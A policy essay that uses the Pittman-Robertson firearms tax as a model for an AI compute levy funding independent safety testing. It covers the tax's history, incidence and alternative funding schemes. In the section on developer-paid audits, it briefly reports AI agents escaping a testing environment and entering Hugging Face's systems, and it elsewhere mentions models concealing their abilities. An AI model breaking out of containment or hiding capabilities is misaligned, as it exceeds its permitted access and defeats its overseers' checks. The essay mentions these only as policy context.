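# The Pittman-Robertson firearms tax as a model for an AI compute levy to fund safety research

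## How the Pittman-Robertson tax works and what a compute levy would copy

The Pittman-Robertson Act is a 1937 U.S. law that reserves the revenue from a federal tax on guns and ammunition for wildlife conservation. The Treasury collects the tax from manufacturers and importers, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service divides the money among state wildlife agencies, which spend it on habitat, research, and teaching people to hunt and shoot safely. In fiscal 2026 (the federal year that began in October 2025), states and territories received about $842 million this way.

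Under a similar compute levy, the government would tax the computing power that firms use to train the most advanced AI models and reserve the proceeds for safety research, especially by people outside those firms who test the models for dangers. How useful the gun tax is as a model depends on what Congress did in 1937, which popular accounts often get wrong.

### An old tax with a new destination

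In 1937, Congress redirected part of the money from an excise tax that manufacturers were already paying on long guns and ammunition. Duda, Beppler and Organ (2017), in *The growth of sport shooting participation*, mistakenly write that the Act "created an excise tax", and an article in Sporting Classics Daily, a hunting magazine, likewise describes a bill to impose one.

Congress introduced the tax in 1919 at a rate of 10%, as one of the tax increases of the First World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms and Ammunition Excise Tax (FAET)*. It repealed the tax on rifles, shotguns and ammunition in 1926 and the tax on pistols and revolvers in 1928. In 1932, when the government was short of revenue in the Depression, Congress brought back both at 10%. Until 1937, all the receipts went into the Treasury's general fund, which Congress can spend on anything. The Pittman-Robertson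 Act of that year dedicated the receipts from rifles, shotguns and ammunition to wildlife restoration, but handgun receipts stayed in the general fund until 1970.

In a press release of September 3, 1937, the day after President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Act, the U.S. Department of Agriculture (1937) said it expected about $3 million a year for the new program. It based this estimate on tax receipts from previous years, so the tax must have existed before the Act.

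The 1937 rate was almost certainly 10%, although an EBSCO encyclopedia entry, *Pittman-Robertson Act Provides State Wildlife Funding*, puts it at 11%. The Congressional Research Service traces the increase to 11% to acts of 1940 and 1941, and Kopel (2022), in *Pittman-Robertson Act of 1937*, also gives the original rate as 10%.

Even the idea of spending the gun tax on wildlife predated the Act. According to EBSCO, John Burnham and T. Gilbert Pearson suggested in 1925 that the tax pay for refuges. Congress then repealed the tax, which left no revenue for the proposal.

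### Why Congress passed the Act

By the 1930s, game had become scarce in the United States. According to Sporting Classics Daily, Ohio had lost all its deer by 1900, and ironmakers had cut down most of its woods for fuel. The state's 1931 hunting rules protected deer and ruffed grouse but did not mention wild turkeys, because Ohio no longer had any. The National Wildlife Federation, a conservation group that campaigned for the Act, blames the unrestrained shooting and trapping of the nineteenth century, as well as the ignorance of the experts of the day, who believed in confining animals to refuges, many of them very small. The Utah Division of Wildlife Resources' *When Utah made conservation history* (2025) lists both habitat destruction and unregulated hunting as causes.

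Texas Parks & Wildlife magazine describes the state agencies that might have repaired the damage as short of money and staff, open to political meddling, and without a science of wildlife management to draw on. Hunters paid for licenses, but state legislatures sometimes spent that money on other programs. This is an example of diversion, the use of protected money for a purpose the law does not allow, although in this case the law did not yet forbid it.

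According to the fuller histories, Carl Shoemaker wrote the bill in the spring of 1937, though the National Wildlife Federation credits the Act's two sponsors and namesakes with devising it. Shoemaker was a lawyer who had run Oregon's fish and game commission for 13 years before becoming an investigator for the Senate's special committee on wildlife. Senator Key Pittman of Nevada, who chaired that committee, introduced the bill in the Senate, and Representative A. Willis Robertson of Virginia introduced it in the House. Robertson had served on Virginia's game commission and knew that legislatures diverted license fees to other uses. According to EBSCO, he added a condition that a state must keep those fees for its fish and game department to receive the federal money.

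The bill had unusually broad support. The U.S. Department of Agriculture listed endorsements from the heads of conservation departments in 39 states, the Izaak Walton League (a conservation society), the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Garden Clubs of America, among others. The firearms industry backed it after a negotiation. Shoemaker had proposed letting the federal government keep up to 10% of the money for administration, and Charles L. Horn of the Federal Cartridge Company, an ammunition maker, persuaded him to lower the limit to 8%. Horn was bargaining over how much of the tax would go to conservation work, and the tax rate did not change.

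Garden clubs also helped. The bill stalled in the House Agriculture Committee, where Representative Scott Lucas of Illinois was supposed to move it along. Shoemaker urged women's groups in Illinois to write to him. By Shoemaker's later account, Lucas then begged him, "Take the women off my back and I'll report the bill at once." Congress passed the bill in less than three months.

Hunters and the gun business were already paying the tax when the manufacturers agreed to a better use for it, conservation. Kopel therefore gives them slightly too much credit in writing that they "taxed themselves" to promote conservation. The manufacturers also had an obvious interest in it, because few people buy shotguns where there is no game.

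The federal government was already giving states money for roads on similar terms, and the U.S. Department of Agriculture acknowledged the Federal Highway Act as the model for the new program. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Wildlife Restoration Act of 1937* quotes Representative Charles Millard of New York, who predicted that the Act would do for wildlife what federal aid had done for highways. So there is a precedent for taking a funding scheme from one field and trying it in another, although every state had both roads and game, and a department to manage them.

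### The path of one dollar

The rates today are 10% on pistols and revolvers and 11% on rifles, shotguns and ammunition. If a manufacturer sells a rifle to a dealer for $500, it owes $55 to the Treasury's Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau. The tax applies to the manufacturer's price, not the higher retail price, and Congress has exempted some sales, such as those to the military. The manufacturer may well recover some or all of the $55 by charging more for the rifle. Economists use the term "incidence" for who ultimately bears the cost of a tax, regardless of who pays it to the government.

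The Treasury then credits a special account, the wildlife restoration fund, with "an amount equal to all revenues" from the tax (U.S. Code, *Title 16—Conservation*), so no one has to trace individual dollars. *The Pittman-Robertson Wildlife Restoration Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) explains that the Fish and Wildlife Service can distribute the money in the next fiscal year without further action by Congress. This standing legal authority to spend receipts is called a permanent appropriation.

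The states were not guaranteed the tax revenue at first. The 1937 Act authorized Congress to appropriate an equal sum but did not itself appropriate the money. The tax brought in around $3 million in 1938, and EBSCO reports that Congress released only $1 million in the first year and did not agree to pass on all the collections until 1951. A compute levy that copied only the 1937 text would also leave its funding without a guarantee.

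The Service deducts its administrative costs and some small set-asides, then divides the rest among the states by a formula fixed in law. This division is called the apportionment, and for most of the money the formula uses each state's area and number of licensed hunters. A state agency then submits a project or a longer plan. Federal money can usually cover up to 75% of the cost, and the state pays the remainder. Ignoring the deductions, the $55 from the rifle can support about $73 of work, with the state adding $18. The first project went ahead in 1938 with the same split. It used $7,500 from the tax and $2,500 from Utah's fish and game department to improve waterfowl habitat in the state.

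The sums are now much larger. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Final Apportionment of Pittman-Robertson Wildlife Restoration Funds for Fiscal Year 2026* totals $842,403,264, with about $679 million for wildlife restoration and $163 million for hunter education. Texas received the most, nearly $39 million, while Delaware, Hawaii, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Vermont received about $5 million each. The "over $1.2 billion" that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) announced that year also includes a separate fisheries program funded by taxes on fishing tackle and fuel.

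### Taxes, levies and fees

People use several names for charges of this sort, often loosely, and the differences matter to anyone who has to defend one.

An excise tax, such as the gun tax of 1919, is a tax on the making, import, sale or use of a particular good or activity. An earmarked levy, which some writers call a hypothecated tax, is a compulsory charge whose proceeds the law reserves for a stated purpose. A charge can be either, both or neither. Congress earmarked the existing excise tax on rifles, shotguns and ammunition in 1937 without changing what manufacturers paid.

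A benefit tax is justified because those who pay it gain from what it funds, as when drivers pay a gasoline tax that builds highways. The Congressional Research Service treats the gun tax as a form of benefit tax, though an imperfect one, since many gun buyers never hunt. A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, charges people for harm they impose on others. An example is a tobacco tax set to match the costs that smoking puts on everyone else. The government normally expects people to do less of what it taxes this way, and wants them to.

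Congress has tried both approaches on guns. In 1934 it put a $200 tax on making or transferring machine guns, silencers and a few other weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Guns, Excise Taxes, Wildlife Restoration, and the National Firearms Act* says the amount was intended to slow the trade. The proceeds go to the general fund. The Pittman-Robertson Act, passed three years later, directs gun tax revenue to wildlife agencies, so they receive more money when people buy more rifles.

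A cost-recovery fee is narrower than any of these because it charges regulated firms only for the cost of regulating them. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, bills reactor owners for licensing and inspections. Such a fee could pay for a regulator's tests of a particular AI model, but it would be a poor fit for general research that no single firm's license requires.

### What a compute levy would copy

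An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers. Its developer sets these numbers through training, in which specialized chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the numbers a little at a time to improve the model's output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

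New York's law on advanced AI uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips, working together with no losses, would take about four months, and very few firms can afford that. A firm that trains models above this kind of legal threshold is a frontier developer, and frontier developers would pay the compute levy. Training compute would be the tax base, the quantity or value to which the rate applies, just as the manufacturer's price is the base of the gun tax.

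The levy would fund independent evaluation, in which people whom a model's developer doesn't employ, select or pay test the model's dangers and safeguards. Evaluators might check whether a model can give a novice working help with a biological weapon, or break into a computer network unaided. They might also spend weeks trying to prompt it into breaking its safety rules. Developers already run tests like these, and some invite outsiders to run them too. But outsiders who depend on the developer for their next contract have a reason to be lenient, and those who depend on an annual government budget can lose their funding in a bad year. A levy is meant to avoid both problems by collecting the money from developers while legally barring them from choosing who receives it.

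Training compute is a plausible thing to tax to fund safety research because the largest training runs tend to produce the most capable models, which most need testing. The link is loose, because a developer can make a model more dangerous without a large training run, for example by giving it better tools, and a large run can produce a harmless model.

A compute levy would copy four features of Pittman-Robertson: collection from a small number of producers, a separate fund, the permanent appropriation added later, and distribution by rule to bodies that the payers do not control. The counterpart to Robertson's condition on license fees would be a maintenance-of-effort rule, which would bar governments from using the new money to replace what they already spend on AI safety.

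The politics would be harder to copy. Shoemaker could offer the gun makers something in return for a tax they already paid. There is no federal tax on training compute to redirect, so Congress would have to create one and dedicate the revenue to safety research at the same time. A frontier developer deciding whether to support the bill would compare it with paying nothing.

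## Deciding whether to use an earmarked levy at all

A levy is one of several ways to pay outsiders to test AI models, and probably the hardest to enact. A legislature could instead pay evaluators out of its general budget, bill developers for the cost of regulating them, or require developers to buy audits. These arrangements differ in who sets the amount, who picks the evaluator, and how likely the funding is to continue after a change of government.

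| Source of money | Who controls the amount | Who controls the evaluator | What happens when politics turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| General budget | The legislature, each year | The agency that employs or hires the evaluator | A new majority can cut the money in the next budget |
| Cost-recovery fee | The regulator, up to the cost of its legal duties | The regulator | The fee lasts as long as the law it pays to enforce |
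| Audits that developers buy | The developer, in bargaining with auditors | The developer, within any licensing rules | Audits continue while the law requires them |
| Earmarked levy | The tax rate and the amount of taxed activity | The body that the law names to distribute the fund | The money keeps coming until the legislature repeals or diverts it |

### Paying from the general budget

The U.S. government already has a body that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes, reports that Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research in fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million for CAISI. State wildlife agencies received about $840 million from the gun tax that year. For fiscal 2027, NIST requested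 $73 million for AI, partly to expand CAISI.

Britain started on a larger scale in 2023, when its government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. It needed no new tax to do so, which is the main attraction of using the general budget. Legislators can also weigh model testing against cancer research or flood defenses, and add money quickly after an accident.

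Legislators can also withdraw annual funding quickly, which makes it hard to hire people for work that lasts years. Faivre and Cen argue that annual appropriations depend on political priorities that could shift, while a tax on the AI sector would provide a steadier income. Governments already struggle to compete with private firms for AI experts, who are less likely to accept a job that may end with the next budget.

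Guaranteed funding would not protect the testing itself, however. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire* (Spangler, 2026) reports that President Trump has called the worst-case scenarios for AI a "hoax". Officials who share that view could keep an evaluation fund's full budget but spend it on other work that the law's wording allows, such as technical standards for industry. A drafter who wants to prevent this has to specify the work to be funded as well as the source of the money.

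### Billing developers for the cost of regulation

New York has chosen a cost-recovery fee in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in its final form on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The fee applies to "large frontier developers". The New York State Senate's text of the bill defines these as frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

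The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) reproduces the Act, which sets out the charge in one sentence. The state's Department of Financial Services must assess large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" to "defray the operating expenses" of administering the Act, including indirect costs. A developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share.

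"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act does not specify in proportion to what. It leaves the office to settle this under its general power to make rules. The choice could greatly affect what each firm pays. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and five developers qualify, one with revenue of $50 billion and four with $600 million each. Equal shares would cost each firm $2 million. If the shares followed revenue, the largest firm would pay about $9.5 million and the others about $115,000 each.

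The same department already charges cryptocurrency firms for their supervision, and its method there suggests what it might do. *NYDFS Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity* (Cabral, Weed and Castaneda, 2023) explains one component of that charge. The department classes licensed firms as small, medium or large by their number of transactions in New York in the previous year. It uses 5%, 15% or 30% of its total supervisory hours in the calculation, depending on the category, and firms in the same category pay the same amount.

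Under the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Billing and Assessment Process*, cryptocurrency firms receive five bills a year. The first four are quarterly installments based on the department's estimated budget, and the fifth adjusts the total to match the actual cost of supervision. This lets the department recover its costs even when its forecast is wrong. A fixed-rate tax has no such correction, so its recipients get only what it raises, whatever their costs.

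The penalties for not paying New York's AI assessment are less clear than those for not filing. A developer that fails to file its disclosure, or to correct false information in it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. For unpaid assessments, the office may levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean that a developer that refuses to pay will owe double, or it could just restate the original debt, in which case there is no financial penalty for paying late. The Act describes these charges as additional to any other liability, which favors the first reading. The ban on operating without having paid is probably the stronger threat.

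The assessment pays for little beyond administration. The office will receive and review safety incident reports and, from 2028, publish an annual report. The Act requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not give the office a budget for testing models itself. The assessment also could not support a research program such as the new center at Binghamton University, which the State University of New York says will do foundational technical research on AI safety, security and transparency.

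The office is also still small. Spangler reports that in September 2026 Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire, a deputy director who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. By then, President Trump had created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the task force succeeded against the RAISE Act, New York would lose both the fee and the duties it pays for.

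#### The European Union's supervisory fee

A levy needs to be calculated with care, as a European fee on large online platforms shows. Under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online content, the European Commission charges the largest platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. Each service's share depends mainly on its average number of monthly users in the EU, and no provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year.

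Meta and TikTok challenged their fees. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in those decisions instead of first adopting it in a general regulation. The court did not exempt either company from the fee, and it left the existing charges in effect for up to twelve months so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

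An American court would apply different law, but New York could face a similar dispute because it hasn't defined "pro rata". It would be safer for the office to publish a formula as a formal rule before it sends any bills.

Meta also objected that platforms with losses paid nothing, however many users they had, and that profitable companies had to cover the difference. This happened because the fee was capped at a share of net income. A compute levy with the same cap could exempt a developer that spent heavily on training runs but had not yet made a profit.

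### Audits that developers buy

Instead of collecting money, lawmakers can require developers to hire their own auditors. Illinois has done this in SB 315, with audits beginning in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also rely on audits that developers pay for.

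When developers pay their own auditors, the government does not have to fund the audits, and spending can grow with the number of firms. But because the developer also selects the auditor, the audit is not an independent evaluation.

Good experimental evidence shows that the method of payment matters, though it comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements.

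Under the usual system, many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, and in the second year it also rewarded accuracy, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the central pool alone. A smokestack reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about whether an AI model might deceive its users. Even so, the result is evidence against letting developers choose their auditors, and a levy could fund a central pool.

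New York lawmakers have proposed something between the two. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a bill from October 2026 that would require independent, state-licensed examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. It would cover frontier model developers that have spent more than $1 billion on those models over three years. Licensing can keep out incompetent examiners, and the threat of losing a license gives the others a reason to be honest. But licensing alone does not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed examiner.

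Researchers' access to company information can matter as much as their funding. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Fox-Sowell that the outside researchers who investigated had limited access to company information and only a few days to work. More money would not have given them more time. Whichever of the four ways of paying is used, researchers also need a legal right of access.

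### The case for earmarking

Most economists start out suspicious of earmarking, because it stops a government from moving money to where it would do the most good. James Buchanan's classic defense, *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963), compares a general budget to a shop that sells its goods only in a bundle. Voters pay a single tax bill and receive schools, roads and police in proportions they did not choose.

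A voter might gladly pay $5 more for AI testing but nothing more for roads. If every tax increase goes into the general fund, that voter may oppose an increase because most of the money will go to other services. Another voter may have the opposite preference and oppose the same increase. With a separate tax for each purpose, voters can compare the price of each service with its value and support the ones they think are worth it. Buchanan's argument does not imply that earmarked services always get more money, since separate taxes also let voters see when a service costs more than they think it is worth.

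The argument works best when the same people pay the tax, benefit from the service and vote on both. A compute levy would initially fall on a handful of developers, while nearly everyone would benefit from safer AI. The service would seem free to most voters, so their support would reveal little about whether it was worth the cost. Customers would pay whatever part of the tax developers passed on, but they would find it hard to see that they were paying it.

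Later economists gave a different reason for earmarking, one that suits AI better. Brett and Keen (2000), in *Political uncertainty and the earmarking of environmental taxes*, consider politicians who do not know who will succeed them. Such politicians may tie a green tax to a particular use, even though this makes the budget less flexible, so that a successor cannot spend the proceeds on something worse.

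Lawmakers who think AI testing is important and expect later governments to neglect it are in the same position. A permanent appropriation would only partly restrain those governments, because a later Congress could repeal it. But the money would keep arriving until opponents assembled a majority for repeal, whereas under an annual budget supporters would have to win a vote every year.

Taxes also have a procedural advantage in the United States. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents prevent a vote by prolonging debate. As Faivre and Cen point out, Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority through budget reconciliation. The Senate's rules exclude provisions from that process if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to another aim. Congress could probably create the levy and its fund this way, but a rule requiring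 developers to admit evaluators would very likely need a separate bill and 60 votes.

A levy can fund work that benefits the whole field, which fees and private audits mostly cannot. A reliable test for whether a model is concealing its abilities, for instance, might take years and several failed attempts to develop, and a developer that paid for it would also be helping its rivals. Faivre and Cen include standards, evaluation tools and incident-reporting systems among the things that no single company will fully fund. For routine checks of a particular model, however, a fee is simpler and matches the cost more closely.

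### The case against earmarking

A levy's revenue depends on its rate and base, so it may not match what evaluators need. If developers used ten times as much training compute and the rate per operation stayed the same, receipts would rise tenfold, but there might not be ten times as many people able to do the testing. If developers instead found ways to make models more capable with less training compute, receipts would fall while the dangers grew.

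An industry slowdown would be an especially bad time for levy revenue to fall. In September 2026, according to Spangler, executives of several major AI companies called for the whole industry to slow development. If companies did so by training fewer large models, a compute levy would bring in less, but someone would still have to test the existing models and work out when it was safe to resume. A reserve built up in busy years could cover the gap, if the law allowed the fund to keep one.

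Cost-recovery fees can also be rigid if a legislature writes too much detail into the law. Faivre and Cen cite the fees that tobacco companies pay toward their regulation by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration as a precedent for AI. Congress fixed the total in advance, at $712 million a year from 2019, and listed the classes of product whose makers had to contribute. It wrote the list before e-cigarettes became popular, so for years their makers paid no fee, even though reviewing their products took up much of the agency's time. This problem could be worse for AI, because AI products change faster than tobacco products.

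#### Money that replaces other money

The most damaging objection to an earmarked levy is that it may not increase total funding. If a legislature was going to spend $10 million on testing anyway, it can use $10 million from the levy instead and spend its own money elsewhere. The accounts will show every levy dollar going to testing, even though total spending on testing will not have increased.

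Federal highway aid, the program that Congress copied for the Pittman-Robertson Act, provides some discouraging evidence. In *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending*, Brian Knight (2002) examined whether federal grants increased states' total highway spending. States that care more about roads may both seek larger grants and spend more themselves, so Knight looked at the part of each state's grant that came from the political power of its members of Congress, such as seats on the committees that write highway bills. Those grants displaced so much of the states' own spending that total spending rose little or not at all.

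Earmarking worked better for school lotteries. In *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, Evans and Zhang (2007) compared states over time, including the sixteen that earmarked lottery profits for primary and secondary schools. They found that an extra dollar of earmarked profit raised school spending by more than 50 cents but less than a dollar.

In both cases, states already spent heavily on the services, so they had plenty of money to withdraw. Much less public money goes to AI testing. If a levy raised $100 million a year and Congress responded by canceling the whole $10 million for CAISI, evaluators as a group would still be $90 million better off. The larger risk is that Congress would withhold money it has not yet committed, such as the increase that NIST requested for 2027 or the budget increases that might follow an accident. A maintenance-of-effort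 rule based on 2026 spending would protect the $10 million but not these increases.

Developers could also withdraw money. A firm that now pays outside testers might stop, reasoning that it has already paid the levy. Whether that would be a loss depends on how good those tests were.

### Other claims on an AI tax

Supporters of a safety levy would also have to compete with people who want to tax AI for other reasons. Faivre and Cen identify three purposes for such a tax, which are discouraging harm, redistributing AI's gains and costs, and funding oversight. The purpose affects the size of the tax. A corrective tax should roughly match the harm done, which is almost impossible to know for a catastrophe that may never happen. A tax for oversight only has to cover the cost of that oversight, and Faivre and Cen recommend setting it no higher than necessary to do so.

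Only a few proposals direct money to safety research. Eyal and Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, would rework existing R&D tax credits to reward basic and applied work on AI safety. Consumers would get credits for buying safe AI products, and firms that failed to comply would face escalating tax penalties, which would fund public research on AI safety.

This system of penalties and credits resembles an earmarked levy, but if the penalties worked, more firms would comply and the research fund would shrink. The credits would reward developers for their own safety work, which outsiders would have little control over. A levy on all frontier training would take money from careful and careless developers alike, which seems less fair but would give evaluators an income that does not depend on misconduct.

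Other plans would help people who lose work or income to AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose "token taxes", surcharges on the use of AI models, to make up for tax revenue lost when machines replace workers. They argue that AI safety researchers have concentrated on dangerous capabilities and neglected economic risks. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, with contributions from technology firms, to support workers, infrastructure and environmental measures. According to Faivre and Cen, Virginia has approved what appears to be the first U.S. tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

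Senator Bernie Sanders wants to give the public a share of AI companies. *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* (Leddy) describes his June 2026 bill, which would impose a one-time tax of 50% of a company's equity. The tax would apply to firms with gross receipts from AI above $200 million, including data center operators and makers of advanced robots. The shares would go into a public wealth fund that could make yearly payments to Americans. A company that failed to hand over its shares would owe an additional $1 million, which is very little compared with the value of half a large AI firm.

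Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government cannot regulate companies neutrally while it owns part of them. The objection has some merit for safety testing. If a federal evaluator found a serious danger in a popular model, announcing it could lower the value of the fund that sends citizens their checks. A compute levy creates a weaker version of the same conflict, because the evaluators' funding would rise as companies did more training.

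Some proposals would slow AI development and reallocate computing power without necessarily moving any money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to reserve minimum shares of a developer's compute for customers and for transparent safety research. The plan would also limit the models that developers use for research and set a monthly ceiling on risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for using the time gained from slower development to do safety research.

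A reserved share of compute is in effect a levy in kind, but it could leave the developer in charge of the research. Independent evaluators would benefit only if the law gave them some of the reserved machines. The same paper also raises doubts about how much extra compute would help. If much safety progress happens without dedicated compute, adding more safety compute achieves relatively little, while slowing the research that makes models more capable gives that progress more time. A levy would still be of some use in that case because it pays for staff as well as machines. However, evaluators with a modest budget may learn more from three months with a model than well-funded evaluators would in three days.

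## Comparing who pays with who benefits

The usual defense of the gun tax is that the people who pay it benefit from better hunting. To judge whether a compute levy could be defended the same way, we need to distinguish who hands over the money, who bears the cost, and who benefits from the spending. Gun makers hand over the federal tax but may not bear much of its cost, and many of the people who benefit have never bought a gun.

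### Who bears the cost of a gun tax

Some evidence on who bears a gun tax comes from California. Since July 2024 the state has charged its own 11% tax on retail sales of guns and ammunition, on top of the federal one. Two dealers suing the state say in Poway Weapons & Gear's *Verified Amended Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Other Relief* (2026) that they added the tax as a separate line on customers' receipts. They expected a profit of 2.7% on a typical popular gun before the tax, so they could not have absorbed 11%. For a Glock 19 pistol at the average price of $574, that margin would be about $15.50, and the state tax is $63.

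The dealers have a reason to emphasize this, because their case depends on showing that the tax burdens gun buyers. Listing the tax on a receipt doesn't prove who bears it either, since a dealer can lower the pre-tax price to offset it, and dealers also lose any sales that the tax deters. But with margins this thin, customers must be paying most of the tax, as a California Senate committee predicted before the bill passed.

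The federal tax is charged earlier in the supply chain, to manufacturers, whose margins may be wider. But their competitors owe the same rates, so they can raise prices without losing customers to one another, and buyers probably bear most of this tax too. The industry still takes credit for the money, and its trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), calls it "America's largest contributor to conservation and access" in *Pittman-Robertson Excise Tax*.

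### How gun buyers and hunters drifted apart

In 1937 Congress earmarked only the tax receipts from long guns and ammunition, which Duda and colleagues describe as the equipment hunters used. A legislator could reasonably assume that someone who bought a shotgun would hunt with it and benefit from more game. This assumption weakened in 1970, when Congress added the handgun tax to the fund, and weakened further as fewer Americans hunted and more bought guns.

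Casellas Connors and Rea (2022), in *Violent Entanglements*, compared the four largest sources of revenue for state wildlife agencies and found that the gun tax was becoming more important as gun sales rose. They argue that this undermines the "user pays" model, in which hunters fund the wildlife they hunt. Their article for general readers, *Should the U.S. continue to fund conservation through gun sales?*, gives some of the figures. The number of hunters fell from a peak of 17 million in 1982 to 11.5 million in 2016, when Gallup estimated that 93 million Americans owned guns, so about one gun owner in eight hunted. The money distributed to the states more than tripled after adjusting for inflation, from $247 million in 1998 to $829 million in 2018.

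Counting owners exaggerates the gap, because someone who hunts every fall buys more ammunition than someone who keeps a pistol in a drawer. The share of spending is a better measure. Southwick Associates' *Proportions of Excise Taxes Generated by Hunting and Non-Hunting Activities* (2021) estimates it from tax collections, typical trade markups and a regular survey of how buyers intend to use their purchases. Southwick is a consulting firm that works closely with the gun industry. It attributed 22.0% of 2020 spending on guns and 32.3% of spending on ammunition to hunting, or 25.8% of the two combined, down from 36.2% in 2016. The 2016 share, combined with the one-in-eight figure for that year, suggests that the average hunter bought about four times as much taxed equipment as the average gun owner who did not hunt.

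If tax receipts divided the same way as retail spending, hunting purchases accounted for about $212 million of the $821 million the Treasury collected on guns and ammunition in fiscal 2020, and other purchases accounted for the remaining $609 million.

These estimates are rough. The non-hunting share of shotgun sales jumped from 32.5% to 47.7% in a single year, which could reflect people buying guns for protection during the pandemic or a small sample. Southwick also counted gifts as non-hunting purchases, though some were probably for hunters. But hunters would still be a minority after any plausible correction, mainly because 94% of handgun spending was unrelated to hunting. The trend seems to have continued, since Wildlife Management Institute's *Wildlife Conservation Funding, Firearm Ownership, and Target Shooting Participation* (2025) reports that the money increasingly comes from target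 shooters and gun owners who don't hunt.

Hikers and birdwatchers are among the main users of natural areas but do not pay under the current model, according to *Firearm tax for wildlife conservation*, an article from the environmental news site EHN. Some hunters and Forest Service employees have proposed a "backpack tax" on outdoor equipment to change this. According to Rea and Casellas Connors, the outdoor industry objects that nobody can tell how a buyer will use a backpack, and that higher prices could keep people with low incomes away. The first objection applies equally to a pistol, which the government taxes whether or not its owner is likely to hunt.

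### What shooters and manufacturers get back

The gun industry responds that people who shoot but don't hunt benefit too. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Manufacturer excise tax supports target shooting sports education outreach and access* (2024), the tax helps build, run and maintain more than 800 public target ranges. When Congress added handgun receipts to the fund, it tried to give the new payers something in return by also allowing states to spend money on ranges and hunter education. Half of the handgun tax now goes to hunter education and safety programs.

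This is a fair reply for target shooters, but someone who buys a pistol to keep at home and never visits a range gets little beyond what the public gets from healthy wildlife. The amounts don't match well either. Purchases unrelated to hunting make up roughly three-quarters of taxable gun and ammunition sales, while hunter education, which can include ranges, received about 19% of the fiscal 2026 distribution. Changes to the law in 2019 made it easier to spend the fund on recreational shooting, which narrows this gap but can leave less money for wildlife.

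Manufacturers could gain from both kinds of spending, since more game and more ranges should mean more customers. Southwick Associates' *Benefits of Wildlife and Sport Fish Restoration Funds* (2020) puts manufacturers' annual return on the tax at 471% to 1,540%, depending on the year. NSSF produced the report with a sportfishing trade group, and a federal wildlife grant funded by the same excise taxes paid for the research. One of the report's stated aims was to turn executives who opposed the taxes, or were neutral, into "ardent supporters".

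Southwick calculated each year's return by converting hunters' spending on taxed equipment to manufacturers' prices, subtracting the tax, and dividing the result by the tax. In 2016, hunters' purchases came to $4.87 billion at manufacturers' prices and the tax was $852 million, which gives a return of 471%.

The formula credits the tax with every purchase by every hunter, as if nobody would hunt without it, and it counts sales instead of profits, so the result is not a return on investment in the normal sense. It would be high even if the government wasted all the revenue. If hunters bought all the taxed equipment and the rate was 11%, each $100 of sales would produce $11 in tax, and the formula would give a return of 809%. Cutting the rate to 5% would raise that figure to 1,900%.

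The 1,540% figure, for 1996, also implies that hunters alone bought equipment worth about 16 times the tax. That is too high, because at rates of 10% and 11%, all buyers' taxable purchases together could have been worth only nine or ten times the tax. Retailers' markups may have been much higher than the 30% that Southwick assumed, or the hunters surveyed may have counted untaxed purchases such as secondhand guns.

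The decline in the figures is more informative than their size. Between 1996 and 2016, hunters' purchases barely changed after inflation, while tax collections nearly tripled. A growing share of the money came from sales that better hunting could not explain. Southwick Associates acknowledges that many companies paying the tax do not sell to hunters, and that the firm could not measure most of the benefits to those companies.

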